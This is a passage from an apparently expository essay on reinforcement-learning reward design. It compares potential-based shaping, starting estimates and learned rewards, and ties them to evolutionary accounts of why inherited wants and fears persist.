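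In the corridor, one agent starts with all its estimates at 0 and receives the potential-based bonus. The other starts with its estimates at minus the distance and receives no bonus. Both have a learning rate of 0.1 and take their first step from square 4 to square 3. The first agent's estimate for that step rises from 0 to 0.103, and the second agent's rises from −4 to −3.897. Both now prefer that step to the alternative by 0.103.

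Most agents choose their actions by such differences. Adding the same number to the estimate for every action in a state therefore leaves a greedy agent's choice unchanged. The same is true for agents that occasionally act at random, and for those that choose each action with a probability that depends on its lead over the others. The two ways of giving the hint produce the same action probabilities in all of these agents. The result also holds for Sarsa, which Randløv and Alstrøm used, and for related methods that learn by comparing successive estimates.

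Experience overwrites starting estimates. With a learning rate of 0.1, the direct weight of the starting value falls by a tenth at every update, and after fifty updates it is about half of one per cent. The starting values also have an influence through the estimates for neighbouring squares, but this disappears too if the agent keeps trying every action. Since the agent with the bonus behaves in the same way, the bonus must also lose its influence, even though the agent still receives it at every step. That agent's estimates for each state settle at the true values minus φ(s), which is the same for every action in the state and so doesn't affect the choice between them.

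A starting estimate can even reproduce a Bayesian prior exactly. If an agent without a prior starts at 0.8 and uses a learning rate of 1/21 for the first pull, 1/22 for the second, and so on, its estimate after every pull will equal that of the bandit agent with the Beta(16, 4) prior. Q-learning with a constant learning rate matches a prior less closely, because the agent gradually forgets both the starting value and its early experience.

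So a designer can put a hint in the reward and still have experience override it, depending on the form of the reward. The bicycle's bonus and the potential-based bonus may both be fixed functions that express the same knowledge, but only the bicycle's gives the agent a lasting reason to ride in circles.

A potential-based bonus can also hold back exploration, as the pessimistic prior did in the bandit. Wiewiora warns that in tasks with a distant goal, the time an agent needs to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting estimates are too low. With optimistic estimates in a predictable environment, it grows only polynomially. A designer who chooses a potential therefore also chooses how optimistic the agent will be. Wiewiora advises setting the starting estimates directly when an agent keeps them in a table. The bonus may still be useful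 when there are too many states for a table.

### Agents that cannot find the best policy

The guarantee for potential-based shaping concerns the best policy, which an agent may never find. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this on small grid worlds where the agent sees only a patch of five by five or seven by seven squares. In some worlds the agent has to pass through the single gap in a wall, and in others through the gap in a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ends the episode. The agent learned with PPO, a widely used method that adjusts a neural network's policy directly.

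One of the bonuses they tested was essentially the same as the bicycle's. It rewarded every reduction in distance but did not penalise increases. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned the task. They calculated that an agent could collect about 2 points in discounted bonuses by moving back and forth forever between two neighbouring squares, while the reward for reaching the goal was always less than 1.

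The potential-based bonuses did better, but how much better depended on the potential. With a potential based on distance along the shortest open path, agents learned to cross the lava faster than agents without a bonus. A potential based on straight-line distance, ignoring obstacles, gave no clear benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. This happened because the guarantee requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends, including in the lava. Since the potentials elsewhere were negative, a step into the lava earned an immediate bonus. Halfway to the goal this was about 0.5, compared with 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The bonuses still cancelled out over a whole episode, so dying was never the best policy, but agents early in training had not yet learned that.

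Some agents with the shortest-path potential and the smaller view also got stuck in loops in the worlds with a wall and never learned the task. This kind of potential gives a small bonus even for standing still, as in the last row of the corridor table, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected this caused the loops. They raised the potential by a constant, which turned the small bonus into a small penalty, but the loops remained. The experiments are small, with ten runs per condition, and don't settle the cause, but they show that an agent can go round in circles even when its reward gives it no lasting reason to.

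The limit is easier to calculate for planning agents. Such an agent uses a model of its environment to simulate sequences of up to H actions and adds up the rewards along each. It then takes the first action of the best plan and plans again from the new state. Because the sum telescopes, potential-based bonuses add γ^H·φ(s_H) − φ(s₀) to the total for a plan of H steps. The second term is the same for every plan, so the potential affects the choice only through the state in which the plan ends.

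Chess programs have long used the same device under another name. They look a few moves ahead and add an estimate of the value of the last position they reach, which stands in for the rest of the game. Sorg, Singh and Lewis proved in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011) that, for the planners they studied, every such estimate has a matching potential-based reward that leads to the same behaviour, and vice versa.

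A false potential may persist if the planner's horizon is short. In the corridor with the mistaken potential φ = +(distance), an agent that plans two steps ahead from square 4 cannot foresee reaching the goal, so it prefers the plan that ends farthest from the goal. It never gets beyond square 3, however accurate its model of the corridor. An agent that plans four steps ahead walks to the goal, because reaching it earns 9.70 points and a plan that ends at the far end earns at most 3.84. The two agents have the same reward and model and differ only in how far ahead they plan. Such a planner stores no estimate that experience could overwrite, so Wiewiora's result offers no protection.

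Sorg and colleagues point out that a potential, even a perfect one, gives the same total to any two plans with the same length, start and end, while a general reward can tell them apart. This limit doesn't matter to a planner that works out every possibility within its horizon exactly, because its only error lies beyond the horizon, and an accurate estimate of the final state corrects that. But most practical planners can only sample the possibilities, so they make errors at every step of a plan.

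They tested this on Marble Maze, a five-by-five grid with eight pits and with the start and goal in opposite corners. The designer's reward is 1 for each arrival at the goal, and a fall into a pit sends the agent back to the start. In the first experiment, every move had a 20 per cent chance of slipping sideways, and the planner sampled only two outcomes for each action it considered. A separate procedure adjusted the agent's reward step by step to increase the designer's reward. One version of the procedure could change the reward for any move, and the other could change only a potential.

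The general rewards performed best at every planning depth and brought the agents close to the best possible behaviour. The potential-based rewards fell short of this, even when the potential was the exact long-term value of each state. With that potential, an agent that planned one step ahead did better than one that planned three, because deeper planning added more sampling error than the potential could correct.

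A second experiment removed the slipping and used UCT, a planner that simulates many complete sequences of moves and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. Its early sequences contain poor moves, some of which end in a pit, and these lower its estimates of good routes. General rewards again led to nearly optimal behaviour at every depth tested, up to fifteen steps. The potential-based rewards that the same procedure found worked less well at fifteen steps than at five.

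Sorg concludes in his dissertation that for some agents and environments, even the best shaping reward is not the best reward. Designers usually derive shaping rewards from the task, without regard to the agent's limitations. But the effects of the general rewards that helped in Marble Maze are not guaranteed to cancel out. In the experiments, the procedure kept adjusting these rewards while the agent acted. If a designer stopped the procedure and then moved the pits, the rewards would still suit the pits' old positions.

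## Lasting rewards compared with starting values and starting behaviour

A designer can give an agent a hint as a lasting reward, or as a starting estimate or habit that fades as the agent learns. Which works better depends on how long the hint stays true and how much time the agent has to learn without it. Sorg measured this trade-off by varying the length of the agent's life in the fishing task mentioned earlier, which he calls Fish-or-Bait.

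### Worms, fish and the length of a life

The world is a six-by-six grid with a few barriers. One corner holds an endless supply of worms and another an endless supply of fish. At each step the agent can move one square, pick up a worm or eat. It can eat worms where it finds them, one per step. To catch a fish, it has to carry a worm to the fish, and if it eats on the way, it loses the worm. The designer reward is 0.04 for eating a worm, 1 for eating a fish and 0 for a step without food.

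The agent is a Q-learner that starts with all its estimates at 0 and acts at random one step in ten. Sorg gave it lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, at intervals of 1,000, and averaged 200 runs for each. For each lifetime, he searched a grid of about 59,000 combinations for the best agent reward. Each combination had three numbers between −1 and 1, for eating a fish, eating a worm and eating nothing.

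He compared the winner with the designer reward plus a constant c, again using the best c for each lifetime. This reward gives 1 + c for a fish, 0.04 + c for a worm and c for nothing. The constant is a shaping bonus with the same potential, −c/(1 − γ), in every state, so by Wiewiora's result it acts as a starting estimate. At Sorg's discount rate of 0.99, an agent that receives the constant and starts with estimates of 0 behaves exactly like one that receives the plain designer reward and starts with estimates of −100c. The agent therefore starts out optimistic if c is negative and pessimistic if c is positive.

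Optimistic starting estimates matter because worms are easy to get. An agent that stands still and eats a worm at every step has a discounted return of 0.04/0.01 = 4. If its starting estimates are below 4, it soon values worms above anything it has not tried and keeps eating them. It keeps exploring if the estimates start above 4, because its estimate for worms then falls below those for untried actions. Starting estimates of 4 correspond to c = −0.04, and in Sorg's results the best constant crossed that value at lifetimes of about 40,000 steps.

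The best agent reward did better than the best constant at every lifetime length. The lead was small for lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, because both agents lived on worms. The agent with the best reward fished once lifetimes reached 26,000 steps, but the agent with the best constant fished only once they reached 40,000. Beyond that length, the lead stayed at about 450.

A rough calculation accounts for these figures. Suppose an agent needs L steps to learn to fish and then earns f per step. Over a lifetime of T steps, fishing breaks even with eating worms when

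f · (T − L) = 0.04 · T.

The agent with the best reward took about 12,000 steps to learn, and fishing became worthwhile at T = 26,000, so f is about 0.074, or one fish every 13 or 14 steps. With that f, T = 40,000 gives an L of about 18,500 for the agent with the constant. It needs 6,500 more steps to learn, enough time to catch about 480 fish, which is close to the lead Sorg measured. By this estimate, both agents end up fishing equally well, and the lasting reward only shortens the time it takes to learn.

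The rewards that the search selected suggest how:

| Lifetime in steps | Best agent reward for a worm | Best agent reward for a fish | What the agent lives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | small, positive | 0 | worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | large, positive | large, negative | worms |
| 26,000 or more | large, negative | large, positive | fish |

At long lifetimes, the difficulty is that an agent on its way to the fish can earn 0.04 at any moment by eating the worm it has as bait. A penalty on worms removes that incentive permanently, while optimistic starting values remove it only until the agent has tried the alternatives often enough to correct those values.

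The comparison does not show that a lasting reward beats every starting estimate. A single constant is a crude estimate because it treats all actions alike. If Sorg had started the agent with the correct long-run value of every action in every state, it could have fished from the first trip. But a designer who knew those values would have little need for a learning agent. The three numbers are much easier to specify, and they can do everything the constant can and also express the relative worth of a worm and a fish.

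### The cost of living longer than the reward allows for

The designer values a fish 25 times as highly as a worm, yet for lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best agent reward penalizes fish. The agent would die before it had made up for the worms it missed while learning to fish. The penalty thus encodes the length of the agent's life as a preference against fish.

The dislike remains even if the agent lives longer than expected. Sorg compared the agent whose reward suited 25,000 steps with the one whose reward suited 26,000. The first quickly found the worms and stayed there, earning a steady 0.04 per step. The second, which fished, had overtaken it by step 26,000. Using the figures from the calculation above, the first would have collected about 2,000 by step 50,000 and the second about 2,800.

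More experience would not help the worm-eater. Because some of its steps are random, it may catch a fish by accident, but each catch brings a negative agent reward and further lowers its estimate for fishing. If an agent with the plain designer reward had settled among the worms, each accidental fish would raise its estimates for the steps that led there, and given enough time, Q-learning would lead it to fish whatever its starting estimates.

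A reward can also go out of date when only the agent changes. Sorg varied the share of random actions and found that the more often the agent acted at random, the longer its life had to be before the best reward favoured fish. This is because a random action may be "eat", which loses the bait. There are six actions, so an agent that acts at random one step in ten has a one in sixty chance of eating its bait at random on each step. Over a ten-step walk, it loses the bait about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 58 per cent for an agent that acts at random half the time. If an engineer chose a reward for the more random agent and later made that agent less random, fishing might become worth learning, but the reward would still penalise fish.

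### Inherited goals and inherited habits

Sorg found his rewards by exhaustive search, whereas *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) used natural selection in a simulated world of plants, predators, walls and sheltering trees. Each creature inherited a lasting standard for judging its situation and a set of starting behaviours.

The creature had two small neural networks. The action network turned what the creature sensed into movements. Its starting weights were inborn, and learning changed them. The evaluation network turned the same sensory input into a single number rating the creature's present situation, and its weights never changed during the creature's life. After each action, the creature compared its new evaluation with the previous one. If the number had risen, learning made that action more likely in similar situations, and if it had fallen,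 less likely. Offspring inherited the genes for both networks, with mutations, but nothing their parents had learned.

*Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) argues that something like the evaluation network has to be inborn, because learning can improve behaviour only if some measure distinguishes improvements from mistakes. If a creature had to learn that measure too, it would need a second measure to guide that learning, then a third, and so on without end. At least one measure must therefore be unlearned. The argument requires that learning not change this measure, but the measure doesn't have to be accurate.

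The creatures' learning signal is the change in evaluation from one moment to the next, which has the same form as a potential-based bonus without discounting. Such bonuses cancel out when summed over a whole walk, but these creatures instead reinforce each action according to what happens immediately afterwards, like a planner that looks only one step ahead. They therefore learn to go wherever the evaluation rises, even if it doesn't match what is good for them. They also learn fast, because the learning rule can repeat the same update up to 20 times after a success, so a creature's inborn habits may not survive long if its evaluation network favours different actions.

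Ackley and Littman found that populations that both learned and evolved were more successful than those that did only one. They then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit, until it died out. They linked its long success to the Baldwin effect. Creatures that can learn a useful behaviour survive more often, and among their descendants selection favours those born closer to that behaviour. After many generations, the young may start life with a behaviour that each earlier generation had to learn through the evaluation network.

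They linked the extinction to what they called shielding, in which one trait keeps natural selection from acting on the faults of another. When newborns in the two-network design already behave well and reproduce before learning does much damage, selection hardly acts against a fault in the evaluation network. But a creature with this fault gets worse with experience, because learning guided by the faulty evaluation overwrites the good habits it inherited.

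The numbers behind the original study are thin. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it left the learning rates unspecified and gave no statistical tests. They rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of creature. A trial lasted until the whole population had died or 2,000 steps had passed. They also tested creatures that chose their movements by a short list of weighted rules instead of a neural network. The mean survival times, in steps, were:

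| | Neural networks | Rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |

The combination came first in both columns, as it had in the original. But neural creatures that evolved without learning did slightly worse than creatures that moved at random, which lasted 864 steps. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo capped the trials at 2,000 steps because of their hardware, which left evolution little time to act. The trials confirm that learning under an inborn evaluation helps a population survive in the short run. They were too short to test whether habits slowly take over from goals and then hide the goals' faults.

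Batali and Grundy raise a different doubt. Evolving a good evaluation was fairly easy in Ackley and Littman's world because the evaluation network received direct signals of the creature's health and energy, which decided whether it reproduced or died. Batali and Grundy gave their own creatures no such signals. In one of their worlds, a state was a row of four binary digits and each of the four actions flipped one digit. A state with two 1s raised the creature's fitness and a state with three or four lowered it, but nothing in the input marked which states were good. Some populations still evolved fairly accurate evaluations, and in some worlds, but not others, their behaviour became increasingly inborn over the generations.

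The evaluations also contained systematic distortions, which often improved behaviour. Some exploited regularities in the world, some made important features easier to learn, and some amounted to a strategy for acting. This fits Sorg's finding that the best reward for a limited agent need not rank outcomes as the designer does. Here reproductive fitness took the place of the designer's score, and selection still favoured creatures whose inborn standards differed from fitness.

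A network can benefit from inherited starting weights without inheriting a goal. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), selection acts on the starting weights of deep networks, which ordinary training then changes, and the evolved start speeds up the training. The goal comes from outside the networks and is the same for all of them, so a poor start slows a network's learning but doesn't misdirect it.

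### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

Evolution and exhaustive search try out rewards and keep the best, which limits how complicated a reward they can find. Zheng and colleagues solve the optimal reward problem more directly.

In their set-up a lifetime consists of many episodes, and the agent begins each lifetime with a random policy. Only the reward carries over from one lifetime to the next. It comes from a neural network with weights η, and the agent adjusts its policy weights θ to increase this learned reward, never the designer reward directly. An outer procedure adjusts η to increase the designer reward over the whole lifetime. It follows the gradient

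∇J(η) = E[ G · ∇_θ log π(a | s) · ∇_η θ ].

The formula traces the reward's influence backwards. The last factor is how much a small change in the reward weights would have changed the policy weights through learning. The middle factor is how much those policy weights affect the probability of the action the agent took. G is the designer reward the agent collected over the rest of its life. A lifetime may contain thousands of policy updates, so the procedure follows the influence through only a limited number of them and uses a learned estimate for the rest.

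The reward network also receives the whole history of the agent's life so far, including the designer rewards earned in it. In a world called Random ABC, the agent enters a room with three objects whose values are fixed within a lifetime but differ between lifetimes. Object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. In one example, A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1. The learned reward drew the agent to one of A and C in the first episode and to the other in the second. From the third episode on, it favoured A, the more valuable one. It discouraged visits to B throughout.

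This kind of reward changes as evidence arrives, unlike the courier's fixed bonus for the bridge. Zheng and colleagues found that the memory was essential to good performance. When they gave the reward network only the current step as input, it could not capture strategies that depend on what the agent has already tried.

But training fixes the rule that turns histories into rewards, and the agent cannot revise it. In another world, the values of A and C changed places every 250 episodes. The learned reward began penalising the better object a few episodes before each exchange, which made the agent's choices more varied and helped it recover quickly. Training could build in this timing because the schedule was the same in every training lifetime. If the exchanges stopped, a reward that depended on the schedule might still penalise the better object every 250 episodes. Object B was never worth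 more than 0 in training, so if it became valuable, the learned reward might keep the agent from finding out, just as the pessimistic prior kept the bandit agent away from the better arm.

### When the controls change

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward with two methods that give the agent a good start by carrying over behaviour instead. MAML learns starting weights for a policy so that a few updates will adapt it to a new task. RL² learns a policy network with a memory, which adapts to a new task using what it has seen earlier in the same lifetime.

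A good start was an advantage as long as the worlds stayed like those in training. Agents using MAML or RL² did well from the first episode because they had already learned how to move about and what to look for. The agent with the learned reward began each lifetime with random movements. It eventually did better than MAML and roughly matched RL², but RL² did better over the whole lifetime.

Zheng and colleagues then reversed the controls in Random ABC, so that the action for left moved the agent right and the action for up moved it down. Both transferred policies did poorly because they were strongly biased towards the old controls. New agents trained with the learned reward mastered the reversed controls, because the reward depended on what happened to the agent and not on which action it had chosen. The reward also worked for agents with four additional diagonal moves, which the transferred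 policies could not use, and for Q-learners, although the researchers had developed it with a different kind of agent.

After the controls were reversed, MAML's starting weights hindered the agent, while the lasting reward helped it recover. This seems to reverse the asymmetry, since experience is supposed to overwrite an initialization. It happened because reversing the controls made the old behaviour wrong but did not change what the three objects were worth, so the reward still favoured the right object while the agent relearned how to reach it.

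The experiment did not include the opposite change, in which the controls stay the same and the value of things moves outside the range seen in training. Key-Box, another of the training worlds, suggests what might happen. In it, the agent has to pick up a key, which is worth nothing to the designer, before it can open any of three boxes. Agents trained on the designer reward never learned to open a box, while agents with the learned reward performed almost as well as possible, because that reward reflected the need for the key. If the boxes no longer needed a key, an agent that still got reward for picking it up might keep fetching it. Whether the agent could drop the habit would depend on whether it got that reward in every history or only in those where the key had led to something.

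All of these are small grid worlds. Zheng and colleagues expect the best place for knowledge to depend on the kind of knowledge the task calls for, and they do not claim that a reward is generally better. They distinguish knowledge of what to do, which suits a reward, from knowledge of how to do it, which suits a policy.

### Rewards for actions and rewards for outcomes

A designer can also put knowledge of how to do something into a reward, but the reward then loses the flexibility that helped Zheng's agents. Sorg's two extremes differ in this way, since one reward prescribes an action in every state and the other specifies a goal state. To see the difference in the corridor with a goal at one end, suppose that the action "left" leads towards the goal, and an engineer then rewires the agent's motor so that "left" takes it the other way.

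An agent that receives 0 for choosing "left" and −1 for anything else will keep choosing "left" and end up against the far wall, however well it understands the new wiring. An agent that receives 10 points for reaching the goal will learn that "left" no longer gets it there, and its estimate for "right" will rise once it has reached the goal that way. An initial habit of choosing "left" will delay this for a while. Both rewards last equally long, but only the second leaves the agent to learn from experience which action to take.

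Most rewards that designers use fall between these extremes, as the courier's bonus did. The Fish-or-Bait reward, for example, depends on what the agent eats, not how it moves. If someone shifted the barriers, the agent would learn a new route, but with the reward for 25,000 steps, that route would still lead to the worms.

A designer who can choose should therefore reward whatever is likely to stay true longest and leave the rest to starting estimates or habits. In many tasks that means rewarding the outcome. But the experiments also show why designers reward intermediate steps. Without some reward for the key, the agents in Key-Box never opened a box, and without a penalty on worms, Sorg's agent took thousands of steps longer to learn to fish. The intermediate reward helps because it lasts through the long period before the agent first reaches the outcome, but it does harm if the step stops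 leading there.

Letting the reward change during the agent's life can keep the benefit and limit the liability. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) describes a population of simulated creatures whose reward functions change while they learn, without outside intervention. In a simplified ecosystem, the population gave up a behaviour that was rewarded at first but turned out to be harmful. A reward therefore persists only if the design keeps it fixed. But Batali and Grundy's regress applies here too, because something has to determine which changes to the reward count as improvements, and if that standard is mistaken, the rewards will change in the wrong direction.

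## Evolved tastes and fears that outlive their usefulness

The creatures in Ackley and Littman's simulation inherited a fixed standard for judging their situation. Real animals seem to inherit something similar, since they want food and sex without first learning that these lead to offspring. Economists call the measure of what an agent wants its utility. Here, utility corresponds to the agent reward, and reproductive success to the designer reward. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why natural selection, which favours whatever leaves the most offspring, did not produce rational animals that want only offspring and treat food as a means to that end.

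One answer is that an animal has too few offspring to learn from. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) makes this argument, and *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives a worked example. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has the reverse odds. An animal that wants only offspring tries each option once and commits to whichever yielded more, choosing at random if they tie. It commits to B one time in three, so it averages 1.56 offspring from the option it commits to. An animal born with a preference for A, which draws on the experience of many ancestors, always chooses A and averages 1.67.

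But this doesn't explain why the animal has to inherit that experience as a desire. An animal born with a firm belief that A yields more offspring would choose equally well.

### A want that makes up for a wrong belief

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, offer an explanation based on a single decision. An agent can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. If it accepts, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it rejects, with probability q. Both probabilities vary from one situation to the next. The agent sees only a noisy signal of each, s_p and s_q, such as the tracks of a predator or the signs of a drought. A rule φ turns each signal into an estimate of the probability, and the agent has to use the same rule for every signal, however reliable the signal is. The option's true and estimated advantages are

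Δ = p − q and δ = φ(s_p) − φ(s_q).

Surviving to reproduce has a utility of 1 for the agent, and the act of eating has a utility of y, whatever happens afterwards. The agent therefore accepts when

y + δ > 0,

although it would do best to accept when Δ > 0.

Selection adjusts y over the generations. To find the best value, consider the situations in which the agent is just undecided, where δ = −y. A tiny increase in y turns these rejections into acceptances and changes nothing else. If accepting is better on average in these situations, agents with a slightly higher y will leave more offspring, and if it is worse, agents with a slightly lower y will. At the best y, neither change helps:

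E[ Δ | δ = −y ] = 0.

(Samuelson and Swinkels assume that a higher estimate never goes with a lower true advantage on average.)

The best y is zero only if E[Δ | δ = 0] = 0, meaning that options that look equally good to the agent really are equally good on average. An agent that interprets its signals without error meets this condition, so it needs no utility for eating as such. An agent that makes errors could also meet it, if the errors happened to cancel exactly where it was undecided. But Samuelson and Swinkels show that almost any small change in the circumstances would upset this balance, so the best y is generically zero only for an agent that processes its information without error.

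Suppose the agent always underestimates the benefit of eating by 0.1, so that Δ = δ + 0.1. The condition becomes 0.1 − y = 0, so the best y is 0.1. The want then cancels the error, and the agent eats whenever eating really helps. Now suppose its estimates become accurate, so that δ = Δ, but y stays at 0.1. The agent then eats whenever Δ is above −0.1, even if it knows that eating lowers its chance of reproducing by, say, 0.05.

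When beliefs are less reliable, the best want can be much stronger. Samuelson and Swinkels consider the case E[Δ | δ] = a + b·δ, where b measures how much the true advantage changes, on average, with the estimate. The best y is then a/b. With a = 0.1 and b = 1, this gives the 0.1 of the last example, but with b = 0.2 it gives 0.5. They suggest that the urge to blink is an example of such a strong want, since people rarely have good information that they should go without blinking for long. But if the agent's beliefs became accurate, a want that selection had made this strong to override poor information would lead it to accept losses of up to 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the weaker want.

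In another of their examples, the agent observes p exactly, and all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The true q is always 1/3, but the signal for q is pure noise, equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If the agent takes its signals at face value, the best y is 1/3. Now suppose it learns that q is 1/3. It accepts whenever 1/3 + p − 1/3 > 0, which is always, however small p is. Averaged over all values of p, its chance of reproducing is:

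| What the agent believes about q | No utility for the act (y = 0) | Best utility for the noisy signal (y = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the noisy signal indicates | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| The truth, 1/3 | 55.6% | 50.0% |

Learning the truth helps an agent without the want but harms one with it. The agent with the want sometimes rejects the option while it relies on the noise, most often when p is low. Once it knows q, the want makes it accept every time. Selection could remove the want, but only over generations.

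### Why selection works more easily on wants

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection can adjust a want without representing the reasons for it. If some agents like carrots slightly more than others, those whose diets work best will leave more offspring, however complicated the connection between carrots and reproduction. An inborn understanding of that connection would have to include vitamin A, its effects on the body and how those effects influence reproduction. Trial and error would have to find all of this among far more possibilities. An agent also couldn't learn for itself how particular nutrients affect births quickly enough for the knowledge to be useful.

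They compare nutrition with grammar, where people do seem to have some inborn knowledge. A fairly complete description of basic grammar takes a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would take thousands and might still guide people less well than their tastes do.

An inborn bias would be simpler than an inborn understanding. An agent that underestimated the value of food by 0.1 could add 0.1 to that estimate, which would affect its choices exactly as y does. The model excludes this by requiring one rule φ for all signals. Samuelson and Swinkels acknowledge that the problem would be trivial without this restriction, because selection could produce agents that want only reproductive success and apply Bayes' rule to each signal. They admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but think it equally obvious that any creature processes information coarsely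 compared with the variety of situations it meets.

An ideal prior would make an agent update slowly about famine and quickly about the migration of game animals. A famine next year is still quite possible even after many years of plentiful food, but animals that have changed their migration routes for a couple of years may well use the new routes next year too. In terms of the bandit, the prior would count as many imaginary observations for famine and few for migration. An agent that updated at the same rate about both would become complacent about famine too soon or keep hunting in the wrong place for too long. A lasting appetite for food guards against the first mistake and still allows the agent to update quickly about where the game has gone.

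But the same appetite makes dangerous hunts more attractive. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that selection could limit this by making it unpleasant to leave food uneaten when it is within sight and smell. In one of their numerical examples, accepting an option has a utility of 1/8, and rejecting it when it is in plain view has a utility of -1/4. Applied to food, that makes the total push towards eating 3/8 at the table but only 1/8 when the agent is deciding whether to hunt. The agent's beliefs therefore have more influence on the decision to hunt, where they are likely to be more reliable. Samuelson and Swinkels see the same pattern in people who put the cashews away before dinner because looking at them without eating any is unpleasant.

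In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, Korb and Brumley (2015) accept that wants can compensate for the gap between an agent's predictions and its true prospects, but they call it absurd to suppose that selection would make no use of memory in shaping those wants. The agent in the model makes one decision from the signals in front of it. An agent with a memory could correct some of its errors during its life, so it would need a weaker want to begin with. If selection had fitted a want to the agent's early errors, that want would become a handicap as the agent learned.

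Their own simulation also leaves memory out but lets both wants and predictions evolve. Agents choose between two acts, and their offspring inherit their want for the first act and their predictions about both, with small mutations. Each run lasted 501 steps, and each result is an average over 30 runs. In one set of runs, the agents began by underestimating the first act. When predictions could evolve from the start and wants only from step 150, the want for that act averaged 0.40 by the end. When the order was reversed, it averaged 0.84, almost as high as the 0.88 in runs where predictions never evolved.

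Korb and Brumley conclude that later improvements in prediction cannot dislodge an established want. Their set-up probably lets wants persist more easily than they would in nature. An agent acts on the sum of its want and its estimated advantage, so selection cannot distinguish a strong want from a high estimate. The true probabilities also stayed fixed during each run, so an excessive want for the better act never led an agent to choose the worse one. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, excessive wants do sometimes mislead the agent, so selection favours weaker ones.

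### Inherited information and local information

Robson describes the division of labour between selection and the individual as a principal-agent problem, the economist's model of an owner who has to motivate a better-informed manager. Selection has "tested" food over countless generations, but only the individual can observe where food is today. Rayo and Robson make this precise. The state of the environment is an unknown number σ, and the individual's action x is best when it matches σ. Its reproductive success is −(x − σ)². The ancestral record supplies one noisy measurement of σ, called s, with variance v_s. The individual makes another, t, with variance v_t. With both measurements available, the best action is

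x = λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ = (1/v_s) / (1/v_s + 1/v_t).

This is the Bayesian estimate, which weights each measurement by its precision. But the individual knows only t. Rayo and Robson show that it will still take the best action if its utility is

−(x − σ)² − [λ/(1 − λ)]·(x − s)².

The added term penalizes departures from what suited the agent's ancestors, and the penalty is larger when the inherited information is more precise. More generally, the best preference for an outcome depends on both how much the outcome matters and how ignorant the agent is of its importance, according to the abstract of a 2014 talk by Robson (Tinbergen Institute, *CREED Seminars Amsterdam*).

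A want can reproduce the effect of a prior exactly, but only for the amount of local information the penalty is tuned to. Suppose σ is the number of weeks of food an animal should store for the winter. Its ancestors' record indicates 20 weeks, its own first observation indicates 10, and the two are equally precise. The animal stores 15 weeks of food whether it inherited the record as a prior or as a penalty. Suppose it then makes 18 more observations, also averaging 10. If it inherited the record as a prior, the record now counts for one-twentieth of its estimate, so it stores 10.5 weeks. If it inherited the record as a penalty, it expects to need 10 weeks but still stores 15, because λ in its utility is still one half.

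A utility that took account of the number of observations could avoid this mistake. Rayo and Robson consider a utility that depends on everything the animal observes, but they reject it in its full form as unrealistic, because it would make the animal an automaton with the right response to every observation stored in advance. They allow that wants respond somewhat to circumstances; for example, a cold drink is pleasant to someone who is hot.

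Robson gives further evidence that wants adapt. Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found neurons in monkeys whose response to a reward depended on whether the other available reward was better or worse. A medium reward produced strong activity when the alternative was poor and weak activity when it was good. Robson compares this with setting the range of a voltmeter, which is accurate only if the range suits the voltage. But this kind of adjustment changes the scale without changing the order of preference, so it wouldn't help an animal give up an outdated want.

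Rayo and Robson illustrate the theory with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous overall because there are so many to cross. Ancestral experience is a precise guide to large animals with fangs and claws, which there is rarely a good reason to approach. Hikers often have good reasons to cross a river, however, and whether a crossing is safe depends on local conditions, for which their own judgment is a better guide.

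### Dangers that an animal cannot safely test

Samuelson and Swinkels use snakes as their example of a fear that information doesn't remove. They write that most people stay afraid even after hearing that a particular snake is harmless or that a swamp has no snakes. Few people fear mushrooms, although mushrooms, like snakes, can be deadly or good to eat.

Their explanation depends on how an agent would find out that it was wrong. Suppose that each crossing of a snake-infested swamp brings a fatal bite one time in 1,000 and otherwise passes without any sign of a snake. A meal of poisonous mushrooms kills two times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater ill. The mushrooms are twice as dangerous per encounter, but an eater who survives the first meal knows to stop. The agent learns almost nothing from a safe crossing, which lowers the odds that the swamp is dangerous by only 0.1%. It would take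 about 690 safe crossings to halve those odds, and an agent that attempted that many in a dangerous swamp would have an even chance of dying.

In the bandit, a pessimistic prior did harm by keeping the agent away from evidence. Here, gathering evidence is likely to kill the agent before it learns much, so a fear that keeps it out of the swamp is useful even if the agent believes the swamp is safe. The drawback is that the fear remains when that belief is correct.

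The argument explains why such a fear might evolve, but it doesn't establish whether the fear of snakes is a fixed reward. Rayo and Robson cite experiments in which monkeys showed no inborn fear of snakes. The monkeys readily learned to fear them by watching another monkey act afraid, but it was much harder to teach them to fear flowers this way. At least part of what monkeys inherit is therefore a readiness to learn this fear, which is closer to a prior than to a reward.

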